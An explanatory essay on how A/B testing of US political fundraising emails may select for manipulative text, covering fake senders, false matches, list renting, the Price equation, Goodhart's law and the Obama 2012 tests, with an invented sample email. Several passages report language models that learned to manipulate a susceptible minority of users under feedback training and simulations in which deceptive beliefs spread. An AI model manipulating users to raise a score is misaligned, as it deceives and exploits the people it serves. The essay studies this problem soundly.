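# Political fundraising emails and the selection of manipulative text

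## How campaign fundraising email works and how it is measured

Political fundraising email is bulk email in which candidates, parties and political action committees (PACs, bodies registered to raise and spend money on US elections) ask supporters for small donations. American campaigns have sent mass email since the late 1990s, and it became a main source of money during Barack Obama's presidential runs. Slawson (2024), in the law-review study *Political Spam*, puts the amount the 2012 Obama campaign raised by email at about $500 million. Over the same years, the emails gained a reputation for invented deadlines, guilt and fake matching offers. Campaigns test their emails by sending different versions to parts of the list and keeping the one that raises the most, and this testing may have produced the style. Whether it did matters outside politics too, because companies train AI language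 models on similar signals, such as what users click, rate or come back to.

The message below is invented, but campaigns have used every device in it.

> From: Megan
>
> Subject: Re: your donor record
>
> Dana, I just went through today's donor list and didn't see your name. Ellen Hart has asked you three times. Right now a group of supporters will match your gift 5X, but only until MIDNIGHT.
>
> Give $10 | Give $25 | Give $50

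Fundraising emails often mislead readers about who sent them or why. The sender line may show only a common first name, such as "Megan", which the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee has used. Slawson explains that such a name makes people think of a person, maybe one they know. Some groups even use the name of a candidate whose campaign they have no connection to. On the day Beto O'Rourke entered the race for governor of Texas, one such group sent mail as "Beto O'Rourke Update". Subject lines may start with "Re:", as though the recipient had written first. Others tease the reader, like "Trump said WHAT?!", one of several examples in MPR News' *'Action required,' 'Leadership chose, YOU'* (2026).

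The body of the email opens by trying to make the reader feel guilty. *All the President's Spam* (Hutcheon, Ting and Shatoba, 2020) reproduces a mid-2020 email in which Donald Trump's campaign manager wrote that he had "some bad news" after a review of the donor list, and set a 30-minute deadline. A matching claim and the deadline follow. The matching claim is a statement that someone else will add a multiple of the donor's gift, which is rarely true in politics, partly because of campaign finance law. The buttons suggest an amount and make paying quicker, since ActBlue and WinRed, the main Democratic and Republican donation platforms, save card details and let a returning donor give with one click.

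Many fundraising emails do not mention money. They ask the reader to sign a petition or take a survey, and the last question of the survey is a request for a donation.

### From address to donation

Dana may never have signed up with the Hart campaign. Campaigns collect email addresses through polls and petitions that they advertise on Facebook. Roll Call's *Your email address could be worth $8 to a political campaign* (2019) describes another method, the "joint action", in which several campaigns sponsor one petition and each sends it to its own list. For each signer a sponsor brings in, it gets a new name from someone else's list. The sponsors of one such petition in 2019 included 20 sitting House Democrats and what appeared to be a maker of custom trophies. Campaigns also swap addresses of equal value, such as recent donors for recent donors, and they don't have to report an even swap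 to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance.

Campaigns can also rent email lists. Roll Call gives prices of $2 to $3 a name, down to 40 or 50 cents on a big national list and up to $8 on a small local one. Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene each spent almost $600,000 on list rental, their largest expense in raising the totals they reported in 2021, according to ProPublica's *How Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene Juiced Their Fundraising Numbers*. Hawley's pollster had presented the money as proof of support among Missouri voters. Partisan news sites, including Breitbart and Daily Kos, rent out their lists, as Axios' *Web/fundraising email loop* (2021) reported. The renter may never see the addresses. In one FEC case, campaigns explained that the rental company sends the emails they write. Campaigns can also get lists for free. *Campaign Finance Loopholes*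 (2019), in the Virginia Law Review, describes a campaign that got close to 4 million addresses free from a super PAC, a PAC that may raise unlimited sums. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2020) signed up for campaign emails to study them and found that 322 organizations had passed their address on.

So one person sits on many lists, and each sender writes to an inbox that it shares with the others.

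After a campaign sends an email, a provider such as Gmail decides which folder it goes to, based partly on how recipients have treated the sender's earlier emails. Action Network's *Deliverability Guide*, written for activist groups, lists opens, clicks, complaints and unsubscribes among the factors, and warns that if people ignore a sender's emails, more of them will go to spam for all recipients. M+R (2025), a consultancy that surveys nonprofits every year, counts an email as "delivered" even if it goes to the spam folder.

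The next step, opening the email, has become hard to measure. Sending software counts an open when a tiny image in the email loads. Since 2021, Apple's mail app has been able to load that image even if nobody reads the message, so clicks and gifts are more reliable measures. Giving USA's *Fundraising Email Measurement in an Age of Digital Privacy* cites an estimate that Apple Mail on phones and tablets accounted for 47% of opens in the US and UK, and warns that subject-line tests may no longer be reliable.

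Campaigns seldom publish those rates, but nonprofits do. TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising* reports that in M+R's figures for 2025, 0.59% of recipients clicked on a fundraising email, 0.05% gave, and a thousand emails raised $54. Very roughly, a million emails would bring 5,900 clicks, 500 gifts and $54,000. Each figure is a separate median, so they don't multiply exactly, and political lists may well behave differently. An additional email costs almost nothing, but printing and posting an additional letter costs at least 71 cents by Slawson's figures, so a direct-mail program with these rates would lose heavily.

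### A small A/B test

An A/B test sends different versions of a message, the variants, to randomly chosen groups and compares how the groups respond. Suppose Hart's campaign has a million addresses and draws two random groups of 50,000. Variant A explains that Hart is $40,000 short of what she needs for television ads in October. Variant B is the email from Megan. Six hours later the results are in:

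| | Recipients | Gifts | Raised | Per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 50,000 | 25 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Variant B | 50,000 | 40 | $1,600 | $32 |

The campaign sends B to the other 900,000 people and expects $28,800 instead of the $18,000 it would expect from A. Because the campaign assigned the emails at random, the gap must come from either the wording or luck. Luck is plausible here, since two identical emails would split 65 gifts at least this unevenly about one time in twelve. A campaign that tests every week will pick some winners by chance, but over many tests these errors tend to cancel out, while a technique with a real advantage keeps winning.

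The total or average response across everyone in the group decides the matter. The software also logs clicks, unsubscribes and spam complaints, all within hours or days. Nobody records whether Dana now believes that a wealthy supporter quintupled her $25, whether she regretted the gift, or whether she trusts the next email less.

A six-hour test also doesn't cover next year's gifts, which are a large part of what a donor is worth. M+R found that 24% of nonprofits' new online donors gave again the following year, against 66% of those with a longer record of giving. Even so, a trick that loses donors can still raise more money in the end. If 66% of variant A's donors repeat their gift next year, A raises $1,660 over two years. B has already raised $1,600, so it falls behind only if fewer than about 4 in 100 of its donors repeat theirs. Any damage large enough to reverse the result would have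 to be mostly among the 49,960 people who received B and gave nothing, some of whom will stop opening Hart's mail.

Some donors who feel misled by a fundraising email will stop opening other campaigns' emails as well. Campaigns & Elections' *The Ethics of Email Fundraising* quotes the digital consultant Ian Patrick Hines on a donor who has fallen for a quarter-end alarm: "now that person doesn't want to open anyone's email". Practitioners call this list burnout, the loss of future donations when recipients stop opening emails, unsubscribe or lose trust. Because campaigns share addresses, part of the loss falls on senders who did nothing to cause it. In *Panic! Everything's bad! Give me money!!*, Samuels, a former candidate for Congress, calls this a tragedy of the commons. Practitioners mostly guess at the size of the loss. Blue State, a digital fundraising agency, conceded in 2020 that academics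 had yet to study it.

Unsubscribes and spam filters restrain campaigns somewhat, since a shrinking list raises less money. But the restraint weakens as election day approaches, because a campaign that loses has little use for a healthy list afterward. Slawson reports that the industry calls the resulting practice "churn and burn". Blue State counted an average of 17 emails a day from Trump's campaign in October 2020, and found that the donation match the campaign advertised rose from 200% to 1,000% over the year. The agency takes this as a sign of a burned-out list. That may be right, but Blue State sells a gentler style of fundraising, and a campaign with a healthy list would also have reason to exhaust it in the last weeks.

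### Deception, pressure and persuasion

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, counts a technique as manipulative if it uses some level of deception or clickbait. They distinguish dark patterns, which trick people through the interface (for example, with a sender line that looks like a reply), from subject lines that exploit curiosity or press the reader to open the email. Their measurements concern what gets an email opened, so covering the body of the message as well requires a slightly wider definition, in which a manipulative tactic gets a response by deceiving, by withholding information to provoke curiosity, or by false pressure. Deception is a narrower term that means causing a false belief.

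Fundraising emails can use deadlines to pressure donors honestly or to deceive them. Federal candidates must report what they raise, and one reporting period closes on June 30. An email sent that day saying "Our quarter closes at midnight and the total will be public" applies honest pressure, because the deadline is real and something does happen when it passes. The same sentence sent on June 12 is deceptive. A record of donations does not show which kind of email the donors responded to.

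A September 2026 email in Trump's name with the subject line "YOU'VE BEEN AUDITED" is a plainer case of deception. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Trump's resorting to extortion in a desperate attempt to find off Democratic tidal wave* (2026) is hostile, but it quotes the email. According to the quoted text, the recipient has not pledged to vote Republican, has a flag on their "file", and should clear it "before we have to escalate this". The link goes to a donation page. Blue State's example of honest persuasion is a 2020 message in which Joe Biden acknowledged that supporters might be tired of his emails, then argued that the campaign needed the money and gave his reasons. An honest appeal can be urgent, frightened or heartbroken, as long as it doesn't depend on the reader believing something false.

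A rough test is therefore whether the appeal would still work on someone who knew what the sender knows. The test doesn't settle every case. A campaign can set itself a real goal for Friday even though nothing happens if it misses. An email can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Yglesias (2026), in *Scammy fundraising is a big problem*, objects to a last-minute request from Maura Healey, the Massachusetts governor, arguing that she faced no serious challenge and that small donors frightened about the country should give to closer races.

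### Four explanations for the style

One explanation is that testing selected the manipulative tactics. Repeatedly choosing the winning emails makes some traits of the text more common whether or not anyone wants them, which is what "selection pressure" means here. If this is the main cause, manipulative variants should beat plain ones in controlled comparisons, campaigns that test more should use more of them, and emails should become more manipulative as test results accumulate. Staff should also sometimes dislike or fail to predict what wins. Mathur and colleagues showed that senders test these tactics by comparing the emails that arrived at addresses in different parts of the country, but outsiders rarely see the losing variants. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading on a social network* (2024) notes the same problem with private companies, and instead uses a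 public archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy to find which wording such testing amplifies.

Another possible cause is how campaigns pay for their email. Most hire outside firms. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, one large Democratic firm, Mothership Strategies, charged 15% of the money it raised online. In *The Mothership Vortex*, the political scientist Adam Bonica traced $159 million in fees to the firm from a network of PACs that had raised $678 million. A firm paid a percentage of gross receipts earns money from a gift today even if getting that gift loses the client a vote or next year's donation. If this explanation is right, firms on commission should send harsher emails than in-house staff or firms paid the flat monthly fee that The Campaign Workshop's *Should I Pay My Campaign Fundraiser On Commission?* recommends. A client's emails should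 also change character when the client changes firms.

Campaigns may also have knowingly chosen manipulative text because nothing stopped them. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 forbids materially misleading sender names and subject lines, but only in commercial email. If so, campaigns that never run a test should use the same tricks, copied from rivals, and the tricks should become less common where a law or a donation platform bans them. Who has to put their name to the text should also matter. Hadley Chase, an email strategist whose firm has its candidates approve everything, told Campaigns & Elections that a candidate would probably refuse to approve a "final deadline" email. Samuels's case complicates this, because the emails that embarrass him in hindsight went out in his own name.

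The last explanation is that people respond to strong emotion, so fundraisers send them emotional appeals. If so, the same style should appear wherever someone asks strangers for money, and a vivid honest appeal should do about as well as a vivid dishonest one. RKD Group's *Rossi's Roundup* reports an analysis of 3.8 billion emails from 12 nonprofits in which urgent wording was associated with 48% more clicks. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the timing of the emails could account for some of the difference. Nonprofits take in 37% of their online revenue in December, by M+R's count, and if they also use more urgent language then, some of those readers would have clicked anyway.

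All four explanations can be true together. A writer drafts a sentence about a donation match knowing that the match is fictional, recipients respond to it, the campaign keeps it because it wins the test, and a firm on commission has no reason to look past the first week's total. The explanations differ in what they predict when one element is missing, as with a campaign that doesn't test, a consultant on a flat fee, a platform that bans the claim, or an honest email with the same emotional force.

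## Why choosing the best-performing text can favor dishonesty

Suppose nobody at Ellen Hart's campaign wants to mislead donors. Her writers produce several drafts of each appeal, and some rely more than others on false deadlines, vague threats or guilt. Those drafts raise slightly more money on average. The campaign sends whichever draft raised the most, and the writers imitate it when they begin the next appeal. After some months the emails are more manipulative, although nobody decided that they should be.

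In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) made the same kind of argument about research. Labs that cut corners publish more papers, and labs that publish more train more of the next generation of scientists, who take their lab's habits with them. Following Darwin, they say this process requires that habits vary, that the variation affects which labs succeed, and that new labs inherit it. Emails meet these requirements if writers try different approaches, the campaign sends the best-performing version, and writers imitate it in later drafts.

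They also simulated 100 labs, none of which cheated. In the main runs, the labs differed only in how much effort they put into avoiding false findings, and more effort slowed publication. Over time, effort fell to the bottom of its range, even when half of all studies were replications and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the finding. The simulation is not evidence that real scientists or fundraisers behave this way, but it shows that the result can occur without bad intentions.

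### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For emails, z is how manipulative a draft is, on any numerical scale, and Δz̄ is the change in average z from one round of drafts to the next. A draft's w is its relative contribution to the next round. If writers base twice as many new drafts on it as on the average draft, its w is 2. Gardner defines selection as the covariance, Cov(w, z), which is positive when writers copy more manipulative drafts more often. The remaining term, transmission, is the average change in z that writers make while copying, weighted by w.

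If Hart's appeal about television ads scores 2 out of 10 for manipulativeness and the email from "Megan" scores 6, the average is 4. If the writers model three quarters of the next drafts on Megan's email, its w is 1.5, the other email's is 0.5, and the covariance is 1. With faithful copying, the average rises from 4 to 5. If the writers feel uneasy and make each copy of Megan's email one point milder, transmission contributes −0.75, and the average rises only to 4.25.

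Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the line that best predicts w from z. Selection therefore stops if all the drafts are equally manipulative, or if manipulativeness doesn't affect which drafts the writers copy.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything on its own. Critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the game. The covariance can also differ in the next round, as *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out in applying the equation to song lyrics, so a forecast over many rounds needs further assumptions.

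### How far each round moves the text

With a few such assumptions, the shift in average manipulativeness per round is

copying rate × correlation × expected best of n

with everything in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely the drafts spread around their average. If the drafts' results follow a bell curve, the best of n drafts lies a predictable distance above the mean. A University of Washington table puts that distance at 0.56 standard deviations for two drafts and 1.82 for 18. The winner's manipulativeness exceeds the average by a smaller amount, namely that distance times the correlation between manipulativeness and response, because most of what made the draft win was something else. The copying rate is how far the next drafts move from the old average toward the winner.

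In an illustrative case, a campaign tests 18 variants per round, the correlation between how manipulative an email is and how well it performs is 0.2, and writers move their next drafts halfway toward the winner's style. If performance is normally distributed, the best of 18 variants will be about 1.82 standard deviations above the mean on average. The drafts therefore become more manipulative by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.82, or about 0.18 standard deviations, per round. After ten rounds the shift is about 1.8 standard deviations, if the drafts keep varying as much as before and the correlation holds. The average email would then be more manipulative than about 96% of the drafts the campaign started with.

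Staff could easily miss this while it happened, because honest emails would still win often. With a correlation of 0.2, manipulativeness accounts for only 4% of the variance in results, and the winner would be less manipulative than the average draft in more than a third of the tests.

Adding more drafts to a single test helps less and less. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the same quantity for larger groups, and going from 18 drafts to 36 raises the expected best only from 1.82 to 2.12. Gains from successive tests, however, add up. Testing 18 drafts at once moves the average by 0.18, but testing the same 18 in nine successive pairs would move it by about 0.5. In this model, how often a campaign tests and copies matters more than how many versions it compares at once.

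Those figures ignore chance variation in the test results. Hart's test reached 100,000 people and produced 65 gifts. If she divided the same people among 18 drafts, each draft would get three or four gifts, and chance alone would give the results a standard deviation of about half their average. Suppose the real differences between drafts have a standard deviation of 20%. Then only an eighth of the variance in the results is real, the correlation between manipulativeness and measured response drops from 0.2 to about 0.07, and the shift per round drops from 0.18 to about 0.065. With ten times as many people in the test, the shift would be 0.14. Selection should therefore work faster at campaigns with very large lists.

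Noise also makes winners look better than they are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes how companies that pick winners from noisy A/B tests adopt ideas that do little or nothing and overestimate their effect. One measure of this "winner's curse", in *Valuing Winners* (2026), is the gap between the chosen treatment's estimated and true results. Hart's staff will probably overrate Megan's email and the tactics in it. Noise slows the drift toward dishonest emails but doesn't reverse it.

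The argument so far assumes a positive correlation, which theory can't establish. News headlines offer some indirect evidence. *Negativity drives online news consumption* used the Upworthy headline tests to study negative wording, and the review *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that in randomized headline tests, adding negative words raised clicks regardless of the story. The Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes an analysis of about 40 million headlines, whose wording shifted over two decades toward what attracts clicks, though editors may have chosen that wording knowingly. A negative headline can also be true. Banerjee and Urminsky tested which features of a headline raise clicks and found that wording mattered, but that earlier research did little to predict the direction of the effect. The correlation of 0.2 is therefore a guess until someone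 measures it in fundraising email.

### When a few recipients decide the total

A message can win a test even though nearly everyone responds to it less. The amounts below are again illustrative. They are averages per recipient, so $0.10 could mean that one person in 250 gives $25.

| | Recipients | Honest message, each | Honest message, total | Manipulative message, each | Manipulative message, total |
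|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recipients | 980 | $0.10 | $98.00 | $0.08 | $78.40 |
| Responsive minority | 20 | $0.50 | $10.00 | $3.00 | $60.00 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | $108.00 | | $138.40 |

The manipulative message raises $19.60 less from the 980 people who like it less, but $50 more from the other 20. It wins by 28%, and it would still win if those 20 gave only $1.50 each. Because the campaign adds up dollars, 2% of the recipients decide the result. If it instead counted how many recipients responded better to each message, the honest one would win by 980 to 20.

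People differ in how susceptible they are to manipulative text. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) measured individual preferences for clickbait and found them stronger among older people and non-Democrats. Most of the money raised by Democratic fundraising spam comes from a small group of mostly elderly repeat donors, according to Bonica's newsletter data4democracy. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate even when only 2% of those users were susceptible. Unlike a mass email, which goes to everyone, a model can single out those users.

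List burnout can make the imbalance worse. Bonica, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, describes the capital letters and manufactured panic as a filter that repels savvy donors. Suppose 30% of the 980 unsubscribe and the other 20 all stay. The honest message would now raise $78.60 and the manipulative one $114.88, so the manipulative message's lead would grow from 28% to 46% while the campaign's income fell. A campaign that tested again would conclude that it needs the manipulative style even more than before.

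### What the total leaves out

Hart's campaign presumably wants to win the election and to keep donors who trust it. Revenue in the first six hours is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the campaign optimizes in place of those goals. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that proxies become less reliable once people optimize for them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

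*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The simplest is that selecting for a high score also selects for whatever made the score too high. A draft may top the test because it is persuasive, because it got lucky, or because donors gave today what they would otherwise have given next month. The score can also track the goal over the usual range but not outside it. Among restrained drafts, the one that raises the most may well be the clearest, but this may not hold for drafts that threaten the reader with a flag on their file. People with their own goals can also exploit the score, as a firm paid on commission might.

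The harm from choosing the best-performing text depends on how much the measure can differ from the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, pushing the measure higher becomes less and less informative but does no harm. If very large discrepancies are fairly common, choosing the highest scores can make the goal worse. In that case, they suggest, even a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal is too weak to justify keeping less than about the top half of the options. By the same rule, picking one draft in 18 would require a correlation above 0.998. It seems plausible that donation totals fall into this riskier case, since a few people can account for so much of the money, but nobody appears to have measured it.

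Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a stronger result about attributes that an objective omits. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so lowering one attribute always leaves room to raise another. If the machine optimizes until it can't raise its score any further, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the machine could otherwise lower that attribute to raise one in the objective.

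In a fundraising email, the attributes might be the money it raises today, its accuracy and the reader's future trust. A subject line has room for only a few words, so words that accurately describe the email take up space that could go to alarming ones. If the test measures only the money raised today, it will favor replacing the accurate words with alarming ones.

Losing an attribute isn't always a disaster. But a further theorem shows that overall value falls without limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. In the paper's example, a recommendation system that optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality makes things better overall at first, but the losses in content diversity and community well-being later outweigh the gains. Email testing could likewise improve emails at first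 by removing clutter, then make them worse by removing honesty.

Two of the model's assumptions fit email poorly. The model assumes that optimization continues until nothing more can improve, but a campaign only picks the best of a few drafts. It also assumes that giving up some honesty always raises more money, which is disputed. The model still supports the conditional claim that if honesty reduces donations, a test that counts only money gives the campaign no reason to stay honest.

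### Variants, firms and PACs

Consulting firms and PACs also compete, and the more successful ones grow. The Price equation can describe this competition too, because it splits the total covariance into a part between groups and an average part within them. Gardner stresses that the mathematics doesn't assume either part is stronger. In principle, honest campaigns could outlast dishonest ones even while manipulative variants were winning inside every campaign.

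That is unlikely to help much when most campaigns end on election day. Digital consulting firms last longer, but Courier Newsroom, a progressive outlet, reports that clients judge them by end-of-quarter totals, and that "the easiest message wins even if it erodes the audience". A firm with strong totals gains clients and uses its templates for them too.

A small campaign that never runs a test may still get text that its firm selected by testing on other email lists. Comparing campaigns that test with campaigns that don't would then understate the effect of testing.

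PACs that spend more of their income on fundraising can grow faster even if their text is no more effective. Bonica uses the term "spam PAC" for a PAC that raises small gifts by mass messaging and spends a disproportionate share of them on more fundraising. Suppose one PAC puts 90% of its income back into fundraising and gets $1.25 for each dollar it spends, while another gets $2 but puts back only 40% and gives the rest to candidates. Without other income, the first grows by 12.5% per cycle and the second shrinks by 20%. After ten cycles, the first PAC, which gives little to candidates, has more than tripled in size, while the second, which raises money more efficiently, has shrunk to about a tenth of its original size.

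### Tactics that wear out

A reader who has seen forty "final notices" is unlikely to hurry for the next one, and campaign staff have reported that tactics lose their effect this way. The style can escalate rather than fade if readers respond to how far an email exceeds what they are used to. Suppose the typical email in an inbox has an urgency of 3 out of 10, and one at 5 stands out and raises the most. Other senders copy it until 5 is typical, and an email then needs a 7 to stand out as much. The emails keep getting more extreme, but no one raises more than before.

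Something similar may have happened in science. Smaldino and McElreath cite a count showing that the frequency of the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" in biomedical abstracts grew by 2,500% or more between 1974 and 2014. They attribute the growth to pressure to stand out, since scientists are unlikely to have become 25 times as innovative.

Invented claims are especially easy to escalate. An honest campaign is limited to a few real reporting deadlines a year and the matching money a donor has promised, but a campaign that makes up its deadlines and matches can raise a 200% match to 1,000% by changing the number in the email.

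Tactics don't have to become more extreme as their novelty fades. If readers respond to anything unusual, a calm message should do well in an inbox full of alarming ones, and styles would come and go. Escalation requires that a more extreme version of the same tactic work better than a change of tone.

### When testing does not favor dishonesty

If manipulative drafts raise as much as plain ones, the shift is zero however many tests a campaign runs. If they raise less, testing makes the emails more honest, and a correlation of −0.2 would shift them by 0.18 standard deviations per round.

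A binding honesty rule also works if it removes deceptive drafts before the test, because testing cannot select for deception when none of the drafts contain it. Testing would still select for appeals the rule permits, such as guilt and honest urgency. American politics has few such rules. Samuels notes that neither party has the authority to tell candidates what their emails can say. A campaign can still impose a rule on itself, and in the example above, an editor who softened each round of drafts by 0.18 standard deviations would cancel the drift. That editor would have to keep overruling the test results in favor of emails that appear to raise less.

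Recipients can stop the process by learning which senders to ignore. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) describe a model in which creators can raise engagement either by improving quality or by using tricks that take less effort and that users dislike. Users won't consume anything that leaves them worse off, so creators who use more tricks must also offer more quality. Even so, choosing content by engagement can leave users worse off than choosing it at random. Users in the model can judge content before they consume it, whereas email recipients find out that "Re: your donor record" was a trick only after opening the message. Learning may also be slow. In the two clickbait experiments, reading such headlines had no detectable effect on trust in the media, although brief experiments can't rule out an effect from years of exposure. If the readers who learn to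 recognize the tricks leave, the next test will include only those who haven't learned.

The remaining condition is that the metric covers a long enough period to include the harm. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) provides some support for putting effort into the metric. Eicher simulated populations of AI models whose beliefs each had a test score and a true value, and let high-scoring models reproduce more. About 35% of the final beliefs were deceptive, meaning that they scored well but did harm, when score and value were uncorrelated, and none were when the correlation was perfect. Favoring high scorers more strongly mainly affected the speed of the process.

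In another version, Eicher drew a tenth of the starting beliefs from a deliberately deceptive group, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of that difference arose because beliefs from a neutral group could also be counted as deceptive. Deception fell significantly only when he combined random changes to the models with tests that improved and adapted over time.

Counting more than six hours of giving would improve a campaign's test, but less so when a small minority supplies the money. With ten emails to the same 1,000 recipients instead of one, honest messages raise $1,080 if nobody leaves. Manipulative messages raise more than that unless each one drives away at least 11 or 12% of the remaining majority, or about 70% of them over the ten emails. A year of revenue data would show the losses from people who stop giving, but not the harm to a donor who believes every false match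 and keeps giving, since that donor raises the total.

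## What campaign staff have said about their testing

Barack Obama's campaign would not answer questions about its fundraising emails during the 2012 race. After he won, staff described their testing to reporters and at marketing conferences, and two of them showed slides with full test results, including the losing versions. The slides are a rare chance to see whether alarming or misleading drafts raised more than the alternatives.

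### The Obama campaign's routine

About 20 writers produced drafts almost constantly. *Email Testing* (Sutton, 2013) describes the procedure, based on information from Toby Fallsgraff, the campaign's email director. For each national email, the team chose four to six drafts and wrote three subject lines for each, for a total of 12 to 18 versions. It adapted the drafts to four segments of the list: people who had already given in 2012, those among them who had saved their card details, people who had never given, and people who had given in 2008 but not since. The team sent the test versions to random groups from each segment, then sent the winning version to the rest of the segment. It did this almost every day, and several times a day near the election. On October 17 alone, it wrote to 166 segments and ran 84 A/B tests, according to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual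 Testing*.

Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics, said in the talk *What Drives Action Online?* (2013) that the campaign tested emails on about 20% of its list and waited one hour before choosing a winner. If an email went to all 16 million names the campaign had by that summer, each of 18 test versions would have reached roughly 180,000 people. Fallsgraff explained in WFSU's *Bill Wants To Meet You* (2015) that the staff checked opens and unsubscribes but cared most about how many people did what the email asked. For a fundraising email, that meant giving money within the hour.

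### "I will be outspent"

The best-known test, on June 26, 2012, combined six drafts with 13 subject lines. One subject line appeared on every draft so that staff could compare the drafts apart from their subject lines. *What We Learned*, a set of slides by Goff, the campaign's digital director, lists each version's result as a percentage of the winner's. Franz reported in *President Obama's victories in … email campaigning?* that the campaign expected the winner to bring in $2,540,866 from the full list. Multiplying each percentage by that amount gives the projected totals below, in millions of dollars.

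| Draft | With "Last chance: Join Michelle and me" | With a second subject line | With a third subject line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | Thankful every day: 0.55 | Last call: Join Michelle and me: 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.54 | Michelle time: 0.60 | Deadline: Join Michelle and me: 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.04 | The one thing the polls got right…: 0.40 | The most popular Obama: 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.85 | Do this for Michelle: 0.71 | Would love to meet you: 0.76 |
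| 5 | 0.78 | If you believe in what we're doing…: 0.91 | Change: 0.71 |
| 6 | 1.50 | Some scary numbers: 1.94 | I will be outspent: 2.54 |

The best version was projected to raise $2,137,263 more than the worst and about $1.6 million more than the average. The full mailing raised $2.6 million, slightly more than projected, so the test did not overestimate the winner in this case.

The message mattered about as much as the subject line, although news reports credited the subject line. When all six drafts had the subject line "Last chance", draft 6 did twice as well as the average of the other five. Changing its subject line to "I will be outspent" improved its result by another 70%. Even the weakest version of draft 6 beat every version of every other draft.

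In *Crunching data in the campaign cave* (Leddy 2013), the campaign analyst Michelangelo D'Agostino contrasted the two subject lines that played on supporters' anxieties with the hopeful "Change" and the grateful "Thankful every day", which lost badly. Those lines were on different drafts, so the comparison mixes the effect of the line with the effect of the text under it. On draft 6 itself, the alarming lines beat only "Last chance: Join Michelle and me", an invitation to enter a dinner lottery before it closed, so that comparison is between alarm and a deadline. Alarm probably also helped the draft as a whole, since the email was about being outspent, but Goff's percentages can't separate that effect from anything else the writer did well.

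The winning email, reproduced in ProPublica's *I will be outspent* (2012), opens with a forecast that Obama would be the first president in modern times to be outspent in a re-election campaign, "if things continue as they have so far". The forecast had some basis. PolitiFact's *Will Barack Obama be outraised* reported that the main super PAC supporting Romney raised $20 million in June, against about $6 million for Obama's. In September, an Obama email in ProPublica's 2012 collection said that his side had outraised the Republicans in August, after three months of raising less.

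But the email left out that Obama had so far raised more than Romney and had ten times as much cash at the end of March, both of which Reason's *Obama, Who 'Obliterated' All Political Spending Records in 2008* pointed out. Alter (2013), in *Annoying Emails Work Way Better Than You'd Think*, calls the email's line about not being able to win if "outspent 10 to 1" a classic bit of hype. Alter says the campaign did fear missing its target of a billion dollars, though not by as much as it hinted. A donor who had seen the cash figures might well have given anyway, but probably with less urgency.

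The campaign then copied the winning email. It sent "How we handle being outspent" on June 30 and "What it means to be outspent" on July 13. Between those dates it sent "Re: I will be outspent", which ProPublica's *Re* (2012) preserves, adding a fake "Re:" that the original did not have. It is unknown whether the campaign tested that change, but it is a small example of writers adding a misleading feature to a successful email as they reuse it.

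### What else won

A second test, in Showalter's slides, had a different result. It also had six drafts and 18 versions, and two of its subject lines were about deadlines. "Midnight deadline" raised $23,244 from its test group and "There won't be many more of these deadlines" raised $22,405, both close to the average of about $22,600. The best version raised $34,308, and its subject line was only a name, apparently the recipient's. The worst, "My opponent", raised $13,795. Showalter estimated that sending the best version to the full list instead of the worst was worth $2.2 million.

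That test also shows how much a few donors can affect the result. "You decide" ranked last of the 18 versions by number of donors, with 222, but third by money raised, because its average gift was about $122, compared with $70 overall.

Several techniques that worked did not involve misleading anyone. The largest gain Fallsgraff described to Sutton came from links that let people with saved card details give in one click, which increased conversions by about 300%. The team warned these donors in the email that the gift would go through immediately. The team also thanked past donors, at first out of courtesy, and then found that this slightly increased giving. "Hey" was its most reliable subject line, and mild swearing also did well.

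The staff bet on which versions would win, and Showalter told Bloomberg Businessweek that "we were so bad at predicting what would win" that the results only strengthened the case for testing. Attempts to make the emails prettier failed, so the team tried making them uglier, with huge links and yellow highlighting, and response improved. This partly fits the idea that testing rather than intention shaped the style, since the staff adopted things they disliked and had not foreseen. But the surprises they recounted were about formatting and tone, and none of them described being surprised that a false claim had won.

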